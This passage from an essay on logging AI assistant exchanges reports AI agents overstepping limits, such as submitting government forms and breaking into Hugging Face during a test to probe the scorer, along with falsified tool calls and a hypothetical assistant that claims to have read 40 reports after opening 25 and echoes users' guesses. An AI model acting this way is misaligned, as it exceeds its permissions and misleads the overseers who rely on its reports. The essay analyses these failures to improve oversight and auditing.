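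Anderson describes a separate incident in which the model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Submitting forms is normal for a web agent, so a searcher needs both the task's limits and the record of what the agent sent to recognise the fault.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified had minimal impact. It withholds the names of the organisations involved and some details of the cases, both at the organisations' request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore have to take most of that judgement on trust.

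### How firmly the records supported a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating, partly to find out why the agents had done it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that marked the test) rather than by stealing answers.

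A list of intrusions would be consistent with either motive. The investigators could favour one because they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. An agent's reasoning may leave out something important, but the investigators could compare it with what the agents had told each other at the time.

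The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method is likely to under-represent agents that read the messages but did not join in, which are useful for understanding why others did. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple text search for contact with the main message board.

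METR checked how complete the transcripts were by tracing 100 random messages back to them. It estimates that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90 percent of that activity because most had small gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which makes it hard to tell whether one agent's message came early enough to influence another's decision. The investigators reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

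METR was less sure that the records were intact. Over 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified calls METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI had also copied the message board after agents gained access that probably let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks significant alteration is unlikely.

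Reading the transcripts was the weakest part of the investigation. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its reasons seem better than they were. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were also running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them.

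An OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. Checking this was outside the inquiry's scope and would have required evidence about training as well as transcripts. METR's conclusion is therefore well supported as an account of what the agents wrote about their aims, but weaker as an explanation of why so many of them pursued those aims together. Readers also see less evidence than the investigators did, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning and METR had to paraphrase others.

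### Record features that made the findings possible

All of these investigations depended on the text that the model sent and received. CAISI could tell whether a model had solved a puzzle or copied the answer because its transcripts contained both the model's commands and their results. A log with only the final answer would not have shown the difference.

The searchers also needed a standard to compare the text against, such as an intended solution, a set of rules or a system prompt. CAISI found that some of its own standards were poor. Its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up walkthroughs, so a model that did so broke no stated rule. Its CVE-Bench instructions forbade research that staff considered reasonable. CAISI rewrote the rules, and its search tool then raised fewer false alarms. Anyone searching old transcripts needs the instructions that applied when the transcripts were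 recorded, because the current ones may be stricter.

Investigators would have saved a good deal of work if each transcript had reliably recorded whether the run had network access. CAISI had to read transcripts posted by other evaluators to work out that it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access and they were not. Anthropic had to infer internet access from web addresses in hundreds of millions of files. With a reliable network-access entry, both could simply have filtered the transcripts. The entry would have to come from measuring the connection, because the settings in Anthropic's tests were wrong.

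Identifiers and times let investigators connect records. Nepal and colleagues matched 98 percent of the second study's sessions to a survey taken within a day, which let them look for effects on people. METR could trace messages to their senders but had to reconstruct the times.

Finally, the transcripts still existed when investigators had new questions. CAISI had kept its transcripts to measure models' ability and later searched them for cheating. The SWE-bench project publishes logs of the runs submitted to its leaderboard, so when users discovered that models could find future fixes in the software's history, outsiders could check how much this had affected earlier results.

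## Would logs that satisfy each framework be enough?

CAISI, Anthropic and METR could search for misconduct because AI developers and testers tend to keep full transcripts. An organisation that logged only what a framework requires would have much less to search.

The table compares nine useful records with DoD's two toolkits, the EU AI Act and its draft standards, and NIST's guidance. "Required" means a system cannot conform without the record. "Suggested" means the guidance recommends the record or something that would normally produce it. "Permitted" means the framework has a place for the record but lets the organisation decide whether to keep it. "Absent" means no provision covers the record or forbids it.

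| Record | DoD toolkits | EU AI Act and draft standards | NIST guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input and context | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| System prompt | Absent | Permitted | Permitted |
| Model snapshot and settings | Suggested | Required (version only) | Suggested |
| Tool calls and results | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Reasoning trace | Suggested | Permitted | Permitted |
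| Independent ground truth | Absent | Permitted | Suggested |
| The user's stated view, marked as such | Absent | Permitted | Permitted |
| The human's later decision | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| An unselected sample of ordinary exchanges | Absent | Permitted | Permitted |

Of the 27 cells, 18 are "permitted" and only one is "required". The duty in that cell begins in December 2027 at the earliest, under standards that may still change. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the Act's harmonised standards, on quality management.

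### Cells open to argument

The EU cell for the model snapshot is "required" because CEN's draft European standard ties traceability to checking that a system matches the version on the market, which would be hard to do from a log without a version number. But the provider doesn't have to record the sampling settings or keep the old model in working order, and a replay would require both. NIST's AU-3 requires a record to identify the "objects/entities" involved, but the name "readiness-assistant" would probably be enough without a version number. The NIST cell is "suggested" because NIST recommends keeping version histories for generative AI.

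The draft international standard from CEN requires systems to log some inputs and outputs, which is a reason to mark full input "required" in the EU column. But that requirement covers the supervisor's question only if the provider has identified sycophancy as a risk.

The same draft comes close to describing an assistant opening a vehicle report when it lists "acquisition and utilization of stored or external data" among the possible sources of log information. The notes to NIST's AU-3 in STIG Viewer's *Content of Audit Records* include filenames among the details an audit may need. A filename would show which report the assistant opened but not what text it got back. The notes also count "event-specific results" as part of an event's outcome, but their example is the system's security and privacy posture after the event, so it would be a stretch to treat the assistant's reply as such a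 result.

The international draft lets logs draw on observers outside the system, whether people or software, for ground truth, so a sergeant's recount of the vehicles could be logged. The label "suggested" is generous for NIST, because its generative AI profile recommends checking a model's sources but not keeping the evidence for the check.

The row on human decisions does not show that a log built on the international draft would tend to record answers that people distrusted but miss answers that misled them. The draft gives user overrides as an example of an event, and human intervention is one of its triggers. If the officer had rejected the 90 percent figure, the log would probably show it. But the officer accepted the figure and planned on 36 vehicles, which requires no intervention.

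### Three minimal logs

Suppose a mechanic complains in mid-December that the cell's readiness figures have been too high, and an analyst has to find out whether the assistant is at fault. The analyst has the vehicle reports and whatever log the cell had to keep for minimal compliance.

If the cell followed only DoD's toolkit, it has an incident portal, a procedure for root-cause analysis and a log of system failures. The failure log has no entry for 08:14 on 3 December, because the system did not fail. The traceability matrix shows which tests version 3.1 passed. The analyst can tell that the cell had a tested model and a way to report problems, but cannot confirm from these records that the officer consulted the assistant that morning. The rest of the inquiry would depend on the officer's memory. In practice the cell would also have security logs, because DoD's cybersecurity rules are binding.

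The EU version of the test needs the ambulance service, because the Act excludes military systems. Built on the narrow reading of Article 12 and the fields that VDE lists, the log might contain this line:

```
2027-12-03T08:14:22Z component=dispatch-assistant version=3.1 user=supervisor04 event=user_request outcome=completed error=none
```

The analyst learns from this line that a particular supervisor made a request, that the version on the market answered it, and that the software detected no error. This would satisfy a regulator checking whether the service had swapped in an unapproved model, but the line would be identical if the assistant had answered 70 percent.

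A minimal NIST log would contain the line from the invented example, which includes "files=40", the number of files in the folder. An analyst who mistook this for the number of files read would think the log supported the assistant's claim. Logging each file opening would correct that mistake, but the log still wouldn't contain the claim.

The three logs together would still lack the question and the reply. Suppose the analyst then finds the officer's report to headquarters, which gives readiness as 90 percent, while the vehicle reports support 70 percent. The officer is the only person named in the log or the report, and so looks like the source of the error. That is partly right, since 90 percent was the officer's guess, but the officer asked for a check and was told that the assistant had made one.

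### What event-triggered logging does to the numbers

Richer records would not solve the problem if the system saved them only when something went visibly wrong. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 exchanges in a year and misreports in 200 of them, or 2 percent. The system saves a full transcript only when a trigger occurs, such as a timeout, an unreadable file or a complaint. Triggers occur in 1 percent of the misreporting exchanges and 5 percent of the rest.

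The log then holds 2 cases of misreporting and 490 other exchanges. An analyst who classified all 492 correctly would estimate the rate at 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true figure.

The trigger rates are assumptions, but misreporting would plausibly set off fewer triggers than honest work. An assistant that opens 25 files is less likely to hit an unreadable one than one that opens all 40, and satisfied users rarely complain. Logging for longer wouldn't help, because ten years of the same logging would yield 20 cases in 4,920 records, still 0.4 percent.

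In general, if *p* is the true rate, *a* the share of misreporting exchanges that trigger a record and *b* the share of other exchanges that do, then:

Rate in the log = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The log gives the true rate only when *a* equals *b*. An analyst who knew both could correct for the difference, but finding *a* requires knowing how many cases of misreporting triggered nothing, and the log doesn't record those.

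Trends in the log are unreliable too. CDAO sensibly asks teams to train users to flag errors. If training raised *a* from 1 to 10 percent, the log would hold 20 cases in 510 records, or 3.9 percent. The assistant would seem almost ten times worse, although only the officers had changed. If the assistant instead doubled its misreporting to 400 exchanges, the original triggers would save 4 cases and 480 other records. On a dashboard that counted logged events, the total would fall from 492 to 484, which would look like a slight improvement.

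News coverage distorts the picture in a similar way. A participant in NIST's workshops, quoted by Rao and colleagues, said that incident monitoring is "so dependent on news coverage", and few newspapers would report a readiness figure that was 20 points too high.

### A random sample of ordinary exchanges

The alternative is to save full records of exchanges picked at random. The software should choose each exchange as it begins, before anyone can know how it will turn out. If it saved 15 percent of the 10,000 exchanges, the analyst would have 1,500 full records, including about 30 cases of misreporting.

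The standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,500), or 0.36 percentage points. This gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.3 to 2.7 percent, a margin of 0.7 points. With a sample of 300, the margin would be 1.6 points, nearly as large as the estimated rate of 2 percent. But even 300 records can rule out a severe problem, because if the true rate were 1 percent or more, the chance of finding no cases among them would be at most 5 percent.

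A sample of 1,500 would also be large enough to detect a doubling of misreporting. The expected number of cases would rise from 30 to 60, a difference more than three times its standard error.

These margins hold only if the analyst can judge every record. Suppose the vehicle reports are missing for 150 of the 1,500 records, and the other 1,350 contain 27 cases of misreporting. The rate would be 1.8 percent if none of the 150 involved misreporting and 11.8 percent if all of them did. The true rate is probably near the lower end, but the cell may have lost those reports for a reason connected with the fault, such as the assistant overwriting them. Missing ground truth can therefore make the estimate less reliable than a small sample would.

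The same sample could supply the exchanges for a study of sycophancy. If officers offered a figure in one exchange out of ten, 150 of the 1,500 would be suitable for replay. If the results were like those in the earlier example of 100 pairs, where the officer's guess added 15 points, 150 pairs would give a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Searching all 10,000 exchanges

If the cell kept every transcript, it could have a program search all of them instead of a sample. Suppose the program flags 90 percent of the exchanges that contain misreporting (its sensitivity) and passes 95 percent of those that don't (its specificity). It would flag 180 of the 200 real cases and 490 of the 9,800 others. About 27 percent of the 670 flags would be right.

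The search is useful for finding cases, because staff would have to read 670 exchanges rather than 10,000 to find 180 of them. But the number of flags is a poor basis for estimating the rate, because 670 in 10,000 is 6.7 percent, over three times the true rate. Because an event-triggered log understates the rate and an unchecked search overstates it, two honest offices could report 0.4 and 6.7 percent for the same assistant.

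A standard correction uses the program's known error rates:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2 percent, which is the true rate. But the result is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the specificity were really 94 percent while the analyst believed it was 95, the program would raise 768 flags and the corrected rate would be 3.2 percent. If it were really 96 percent, the corrected rate would be 0.8 percent. Somebody would have to check a large random sample by hand to know the specificity that precisely, and that sample would give a decent estimate of the rate without the program.

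Having staff read the flagged exchanges, as CAISI did, removes the false alarms but does not find the 20 missed cases. Those are among 9,330 unflagged exchanges, so a random check of 500 would find about one.

The assumed program also performs well. Its performance might be realistic for comparing a claim about files with a list of file openings, but it is well beyond that of the sycophancy detectors Jiang and colleagues tested. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who said that people ignore the uncertainty in their monitoring results. An office would be ignoring that uncertainty if it reported "670 cases" without the error rates.

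### Tests before release

One objection is that tendencies such as sycophancy should be tested for in the laboratory. Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, repeat the test as often as they like and publish the prompts, without storing anyone's conversations. On this view, a log only has to record which version of the model was running, so that an investigator can look up that version's test results.

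The objection is largely right about the size of the effect, since measuring it requires replays even with a perfect log. An organisation that had to choose between a paired test and a year of status lines should choose the test.

But a test result does not show how much harm to expect. Suppose a test finds that the assistant is 15 percentage points more likely to give a figure when the user has guessed it. If officers offer a guess in 500 of 10,000 exchanges, the assistant will adopt about 75 figures that it would not otherwise have given. If they offer a guess in 5,000 of those exchanges, the number is about 750. Only records of actual use can show how often officers offer guesses, and whether they tend to write "I think" or "I'm pretty sure".

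Tests can also fail to predict how a model behaves once deployed. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that models in real use do not always perform as expected, even after the most rigorous testing. GPT-4o's flattering update is a weaker example. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the episode supports better testing as much as logging.

OpenAI's later replays are stronger evidence for keeping records. They were possible only because OpenAI had kept the conversations, and they predicted the direction of large changes in misbehaviour better than its usual tests did. However, the comparison covered only 13 changes at one company. Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing results from before and after release so that each can improve the other.

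Misreporting depends even less on the laboratory, since an investigator can count false claims directly if the log holds the claim and the facts.

### Permission to log more

Another objection is that the frameworks need no new wording, because they already allow everything in the table. Article 12 covers events "relevant for" identifying risks, and under AU-3(1) an agency can add any content. A guide to Article 12, *record keeping*, sensibly recommends letting the risk assessment and the system's purpose determine what to log, so that the log can reveal any departure from safe operation.

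This is legally correct, and the draft European standard could strengthen it. If a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, CEN would require providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For an ambulance service, where a patient could die waiting, that might be much longer than six months. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. There is also a precedent for storing full text. An older version of AU-3 on STIG Viewer gives the full text of privileged commands, which normally only administrators can run, as an example of additional detail.

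But organisations that may choose what to record often choose little. *AU-12 Audit Record Generation*, which reproduces a companion to AU-3, explains that a system logs a subset of the events it could log, chosen by the organisation's staff. Tarleton State, a public university, has adopted AU-3. Its page *AU-3* lists the six basic elements and refers staff to internal procedures for anything else. One university is weak evidence about other organisations, but limited logging is to be expected when extra logging costs money and raises privacy questions.

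The risk-based approach is also partly circular, because a provider logs what its risk assessment identifies but may need the logs to discover the risk. Providers are losing this excuse for sycophancy and false claims, since NIST has listed both among the problems people report after deployment. Leaving them out of a risk assessment in 2027 would be hard to justify.

A voluntary system can also penalise units that log carefully. For example, two units might each have 10,000 exchanges with the same assistant. If one kept and checked every transcript and found 200 cases of misreporting, while the other relied on triggers and found 2, a commander comparing the totals would conclude that the careful unit had the worse assistant. Participants in NIST's workshops already complained of a "lack of incentives to report incidents", and such comparisons would give units another reason to log less.

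### Acting on a single case

The last objection is that people can act on a failure without knowing how often it happens. If the assistant told an officer that it had checked 40 reports when it had opened only 25, the staff can correct the figure, warn other users and have the software show the number of files opened beside each reply. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a single event, but it justified an investigation however rarely Claude did such things. Waiting for 1,500 records would be irresponsible where a single failure could kill someone.

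This argument is fairly strong for misreporting, but it supports fuller logs, because a well-documented case needs the reply, the file openings and the vehicle reports, and none of the minimal logs contains all three. For sycophancy, one exchange is a weaker basis for action, because the assistant might have said 90 percent anyway.

A single case also does little to help the staff decide what to do next. If they are considering replacing version 3.1 with version 3.2, they need to know which version misreports less. They can't tell that from one bad reply by version 3.1, particularly if nobody has looked for bad replies from version 3.2.

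Single cases also cannot show whether a remedy worked. Suppose the staff change the assistant's instructions after the officer's case and then see no misreporting in the event-triggered log for a year. If there are 200 cases a year and each has a 1 percent chance of being recorded, there is about a 13 percent chance that the log would contain none even if the change had done nothing. In a random sample of 1,500 exchanges, an unchanged assistant would produce about 30 cases, so finding none would be convincing evidence of improvement. If the new instructions had only halved the problem, the sample would be more likely than not to show a statistically significant drop, while the expected number of cases in the event-triggered log would fall from two to one.

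## What extra records have been proposed, and at what cost?

The logistics cell could estimate how often its assistant misreports from a random sample of 1,500 exchanges, but only if each record showed the assistant's reply, which files it opened and the vehicle reports. Three proposals from 2026 describe more detailed records than the frameworks require, covering how people and an AI system divide a task, who approved a model for use, and what an agent did in each session. All three would help more with detecting misreporting than sycophancy, because none includes asking the question again without the user's opinion.

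### The interaction-trace schema

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures. These failures arise when people and an AI system are unclear about who is doing what, or when the people responsible for oversight don't exercise it. The paper proposes a minimum schema of six records, which the table applies to the duty officer's exchange.

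| Record | Possible entry | Help with sycophancy | Help with misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority transitions | Officer hands the check to the assistant | Little | Shows that the officer asked for a check |
| Declared and observed role | Declared: summarises reports. Observed: confirms estimates | Some, if many entries show the same drift | Some |
| Oversight checkpoints | Nobody compared the figure with the reports | None | Shows whether anyone could have caught the claim |
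| Repair episodes | None | Some, if a user objects and the answer changes | Good, if a user catches a false claim |
| Grounding signals | 25 reports opened, 40 claimed | Some, by showing what evidence supported the figure | Good |
| Final decision ownership | officer17 | None | None |

In the grounding entry, "grounding" means tying a statement to its sources. The word can also mean checking that two parties understand each other, and a log based on that meaning might record only that the officer accepted the answer.

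Repair episodes can also be misread. If the assistant had first said 70 percent, then agreed when the officer replied "Are you sure? I think it's 90", a log could record a successful correction even though the assistant had abandoned a right answer under pressure. The entry would need to include the text of both answers and the officer's reason for objecting.

The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow. In such a workflow, an employer might declare that an assistant only summarises applications, while recruiters interview whoever it lists first. Comparing the declared role with the observed one would expose this. But if the assistant had moved a candidate up the list because the recruiter had praised that candidate, the six records could all be accurate without showing it. Someone would have to run the ranking again without the praise to detect the effect.

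The other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024. The airline's chatbot told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The reply linked to the airline's own web page, which ruled this out. The tribunal held the airline responsible. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) notes that the tribunal also declined to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity. A grounding record could have shown the conflict between the reply and the page. An ownership record could have named the person responsible for the chatbot's answers before the dispute reached a tribunal. The dispute did not depend on the airline's logs because the customer had kept a screenshot of the reply, which few users will do.

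The paper says that ordinary logs are "conformance-insufficient" under Article 12 for high-risk work shared between people and AI. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty, and it finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, on human oversight. Supervisors cannot oversee a decision if the record does not give them enough information to judge it. The more cautious reading fits the law better, since Article 12 does not specify log fields for most systems.

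### The audit trail of versions and approvals

Ojewale and colleagues designed an audit trail that follows a model from its training data to its everyday use. Every entry has the same core fields: an event identifier, the time, the system, the person or program acting, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Staff add three kinds of decision by hand. An approval authorises something, a risk waiver permits a departure from normal controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation vouches for a fact, such as that testing is complete.

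For sycophancy, the most useful entries record changes to prompt templates and settings. If replies began to match officers' guesses in November, an investigator could check whether someone had added "be supportive" to the standing instructions that month. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the order of events does not prove causation, so the investigator would still have to replay some questions with the old instructions.

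The trail uses a hash chain to reveal alterations. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The program calculates each entry's hash from that entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 50, its recorded hash no longer matches its contents, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. However, a person who controls the whole file could edit entry 50 and recalculate every hash from there on. For stronger protection, the paper suggests digital signatures or registering hashes with an outside timestamping service.

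Chaining log entries together can reveal edits but not events that were never logged. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum by the developer of a signing tool, suggests numbering each action and marking the last one. If the record contains actions 0 and 2, the auditor knows that action 1 is missing. This works only if the software numbers every action.

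None of these measures makes a model's statements true. A signed and chained copy of the 3 December reply would still contain the false claim about 40 reports.

The demonstration software for this trail also keeps little text from everyday use. By default it can store hashes of each request and reply, with response times and an optional short preview. If the officer produced a copy of the reply, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that it was genuine, but could not recover the words without a copy. Hashes also protect short messages such as "Yes, about 90 percent" poorly, because anyone can try likely wordings until one matches. A hash that requires a secret key avoids this problem.

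### Agentic process evidence

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose the fullest record of the three. They work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code, and their design relies on that kind of storage. In their design, each session log records one run of an agent, and a signed statement links the logs to what the agent produced, such as a change to a program or a closed support case.

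| Part of the record | Mandatory? | Use in the officer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline of events, such as prompts, reasoning, tool calls, results and replies | Yes, at least one event | Compare the claim of 40 with the 25 openings; recover the guess |
| Model requested and model actually used | No | Choose the right version for a replay |
| Policies and guidelines given to the agent | No | See whether instructions encouraged agreement |
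| Accountable owner | Yes | Find who must answer for the figure |
| Human reviewers | No | See whether anyone is named as having checked it |
| Result, such as "completed" | Yes | None |
| Prose summary | No | One more claim to check |

Kainan and Hershman want the timeline to be as complete as the software can make it. A timeline that included the agent's reasoning and the full results of its tool calls would be a transcript, and would supply most of the evidence needed to detect misreporting. But a log could contain every mandatory field and still omit the model's name, and its entry for a finished tool call could hold hashes instead of the text the tool returned.

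A separate program can then check the log against rules written in ordinary language. The cell could write the rule "Do not claim to have read a report you did not open" and keep any readiness figure that broke it out of reports to headquarters. A rule against adopting an officer's estimate without evidence would be harder to apply, and could at best flag suspicious replies for replay.

The paper says that a valid signature does not establish that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. The log store and signing key must also be kept out of the agent's reach, which is a sensible precaution given the falsified tool calls that METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts. The paper describes the components but does not report running them, so the checks' error rate is not yet known.

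### A lean log with full samples

The evidence on sycophancy and misreporting favours a mixed design. The cell would keep a short entry for every exchange and a complete, replayable record for a random sample. It would also run field trials for limited periods, during which it would keep everything.

The short entry would hold the time, a coded user identity, the exact model version, the version of the standing instructions, and each file opened, with how much of it the tool returned. A program could also read the reply once, record how many files the assistant claimed to have checked, if it gave a number, and discard the text. The entry for 3 December would contain "claimed 40, opened 25". This would check every exchange for a common kind of misreporting with little loss of privacy, though it would miss claims that the program failed to recognise.

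The full record would hold everything needed to replay the exchange, a dated copy of the vehicle reports, any reasoning trace the supplier provides, and what the officer did with the answer. The software would choose the sample at random as each exchange began.

A small unit would pay almost nothing for storage. The table is based on assumed sizes of 1 kilobyte for a short entry and 4 kilobytes, or about 650 words, for a vehicle report. A full record is 200 kilobytes, with 160 for forty vehicle reports and 40 for the instructions, messages, reasoning and reply.

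| Records kept | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Short entries for a year's exchanges | 10,000 | 10 megabytes |
| Full records of a 15 percent sample | 1,500 | 300 megabytes |
| Full records of a four-week trial | about 770 | about 154 megabytes |
| Full records of the whole year | 10,000 | 2 gigabytes |

Even the whole year's records would fit on a cheap memory stick. Scanned reports of 1 megabyte each would raise the sample to about 60 gigabytes, which is still manageable. An agent that opens one report at a time may resend all the earlier reports to the model at each step. Saving each input in full would then take about 3.3 megabytes of report text per exchange instead of 160 kilobytes. To avoid this waste, the software should store each report once and record which ones the model received at each step.

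Hegseth wants to give leading models to three million people. If each had ten exchanges per working day, they would produce 7.5 billion exchanges a year. Full records would take 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) and short entries 7.5 terabytes. But the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many records are sampled, and hardly at all on the total number of exchanges. A sample of 1,500 full records for each of 1,000 different uses would take only 300 gigabytes.

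With a 15 percent sample, there is an 85 percent chance that the full record of a disputed exchange does not exist. A model essay in the tutorial published by ComplexDiscovery, written for readers to argue with, calls logging one request in 100 a defensible engineering choice but "ruinous for an evidentiary purpose". The cell could keep every full record for 30 days and then delete those outside the sample unless someone had raised a concern. The mechanic who complained in mid-December would have done so in time to save the record. Staff would have to keep records saved because of complaints separate from the sample.

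Logging only a sample could also create a compliance problem under the AI Act. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding compliance gaps, counts "sampling-only logging" as a gap. The short entries should avoid this gap. But *ComplianceAtlas* also treats the system's output as a mandatory field, so it might flag an entry that lacks the text of the reply, although the wording of Article 12 does not require such a strict reading.

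A four-week field trial with officers who had agreed to take part could answer questions that a sample of ordinary use cannot. Someone would count the vehicles each morning, and the software would save every exchange. The software would also put each question to the assistant with and without the officer's guess, and show the officer one of the two answers at random. The staff would learn how much the guess changed the answer and whether the changed answer altered the plan.

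### Privacy and candour

A full transcript of the ambulance service's exchanges could contain patients' details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Using 1,500 exchanges a year to estimate how often the assistant misstates readiness is a much stronger purpose than keeping every exchange in case it becomes useful, and it gives the service a reason to discard the rest.

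The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, suggests ways to collect less data in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). They include defining precise collection criteria, filtering out certain categories of data, and anonymising or pseudonymising what remains. The draft concerns training data, but the same steps would suit logs. The ambulance service could replace patients' names with invented ones before storage, but it should keep the supervisor's "I think" unchanged because a replay requires the exact wording.

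People may also ask to see or delete their data. If supervisors who had made embarrassing guesses asked for deletion more often than others, the remaining sample would make the assistant look less sycophantic than it was. The service should at least count the deletions. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen says the AI Act's six-month minimum offers a "legal baseline" for keeping logs. It is less clear that this baseline would justify keeping full transcripts that the service chose to add.

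Logs may not identify individual users. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed an open-source tool for inspecting inputs, outputs, delays and costs, partly to meet Article 12. The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which person. The paper treats this as a possible compliance gap and notes that closing it might conflict with privacy. The duty to name the people who verify results covers only remote biometric identification, so many providers could leave individual users unidentified. An investigator who wanted to know whether one supervisor had grown more confident over several months would need to link that person's exchanges. A coded identity, with the key held by someone else, would be enough for this.

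Recording may change what people write. An officer who knows that a commander could read the transcripts may stop offering guesses or switch to a personal account. The sample would then contain fewer of the exchanges in which sycophancy can occur. Ojewale and colleagues say that having logs should not justify surveillance of workers or users, and they suggest field experiments on whether the availability of audits changes behaviour. Without such experiments, the size of the effect is unknown. The cell could reduce the effect by barring the use of sampled records in performance reviews and logging everyone who opens them.

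### Classification, security and suppliers

One morning's readiness figure in a military archive may not be very sensitive, but a year of figures, with the questions officers asked about them, could show an adversary when the unit was weakest. US classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the collection reveals something more. The cell might therefore have to keep its sample on a more restricted network than the assistant uses. Fewer people could review it, and replays would be impossible if the supplier could not run version 3.1 there. Deleting records sooner and keeping a separate archive for each unit would limit the problem, though separate archives make it harder to notice a fault that several units share.

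Detailed logs are also a target for theft. Google's guidance on secure agents treats logs as an attack surface because they can contain users' inputs and details of tool calls. The demonstration software for the audit trail is not designed to keep the trail's contents confidential, and Ojewale and colleagues say that organisations storing sensitive data would need access controls and encryption. Sampling reduces the damage because a thief who copied the archive would get 1,500 conversations instead of 10,000.

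Suppliers have reasons to withhold records. Standing instructions may be trade secrets, and vendors' terms already limit access to reasoning traces. For customer support, Kainan and Hershman allow an organisation to leave out the session log if the log contains another company's secrets. An outsider would then have a signed statement that the case was complete but no conversation to check. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers, which let a supplier prove, without revealing a record, that it exists and has not changed. A pointer would preserve the evidence, but an investigator would still need a right to see the record.

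The best time to obtain that right is before signing the contract. ComplexDiscovery says in its tutorial that a supplier's opacity is a choice the buyer makes when purchasing. This is a little harsh on a small ambulance service with no bargaining power, but DoD is a large enough customer to insist. Its contracts could require the supplier to export the exact text sent to the model, keep each version available for a year, and let a cleared reviewer see withheld records after an incident.

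### Reviewers' time and the case for lean logs

Staff time would probably be the cell's largest cost. If checking a full record against the vehicle reports took ten minutes, 1,500 records would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. A sample of 300 would take 50 hours and could still rule out a severe problem. Software could scan all 1,500 first for about £500, based on the price UK AISI paid to search long transcripts for one type of statement, but staff would still have to check some results by hand. Replaying 150 suitable exchanges in four versions each would add 600 runs, or 6 percent of the assistant's annual use.

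Organisations have good reasons to log less. Ojewale and colleagues themselves advise them to minimise personal content and to prefer metadata (facts about an exchange, such as its time and length) to raw text. Stored conversations can be leaked, subpoenaed or misused. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court issued a broad order to preserve records, which was later replaced by a narrower, negotiated arrangement. An organisation that keeps more text has more to search and hand over when someone sues, and it gains nothing from the extra text if nobody reads it.

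This argument should be accepted for a florist's delivery assistant, where short entries and a sycophancy test before release would be enough. It is also persuasive for most of the cell's 10,000 exchanges, so the design discards their text. It fails for the sample, because metadata cannot show whether an officer stated a view or how the assistant responded. Keeping a few hundred well-protected records is reasonable where a wrong figure could leave a patient without an ambulance.

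### What regulators and standards bodies are considering

European regulators may soon clarify how far privacy law limits AI logs. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) said that the Board and the Commission were writing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported in June that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. Regulators would remove much of the legal doubt about the design if they accepted a small random sample of full records as proportionate in those guidelines.

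The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is also close to completion. Its final ballot opened on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, and iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. The draft covers which events to log, security, privacy and performance. It is probably too late to add a sampling requirement to the standard, but the Commission could still recommend one in its guidelines on high-risk systems.

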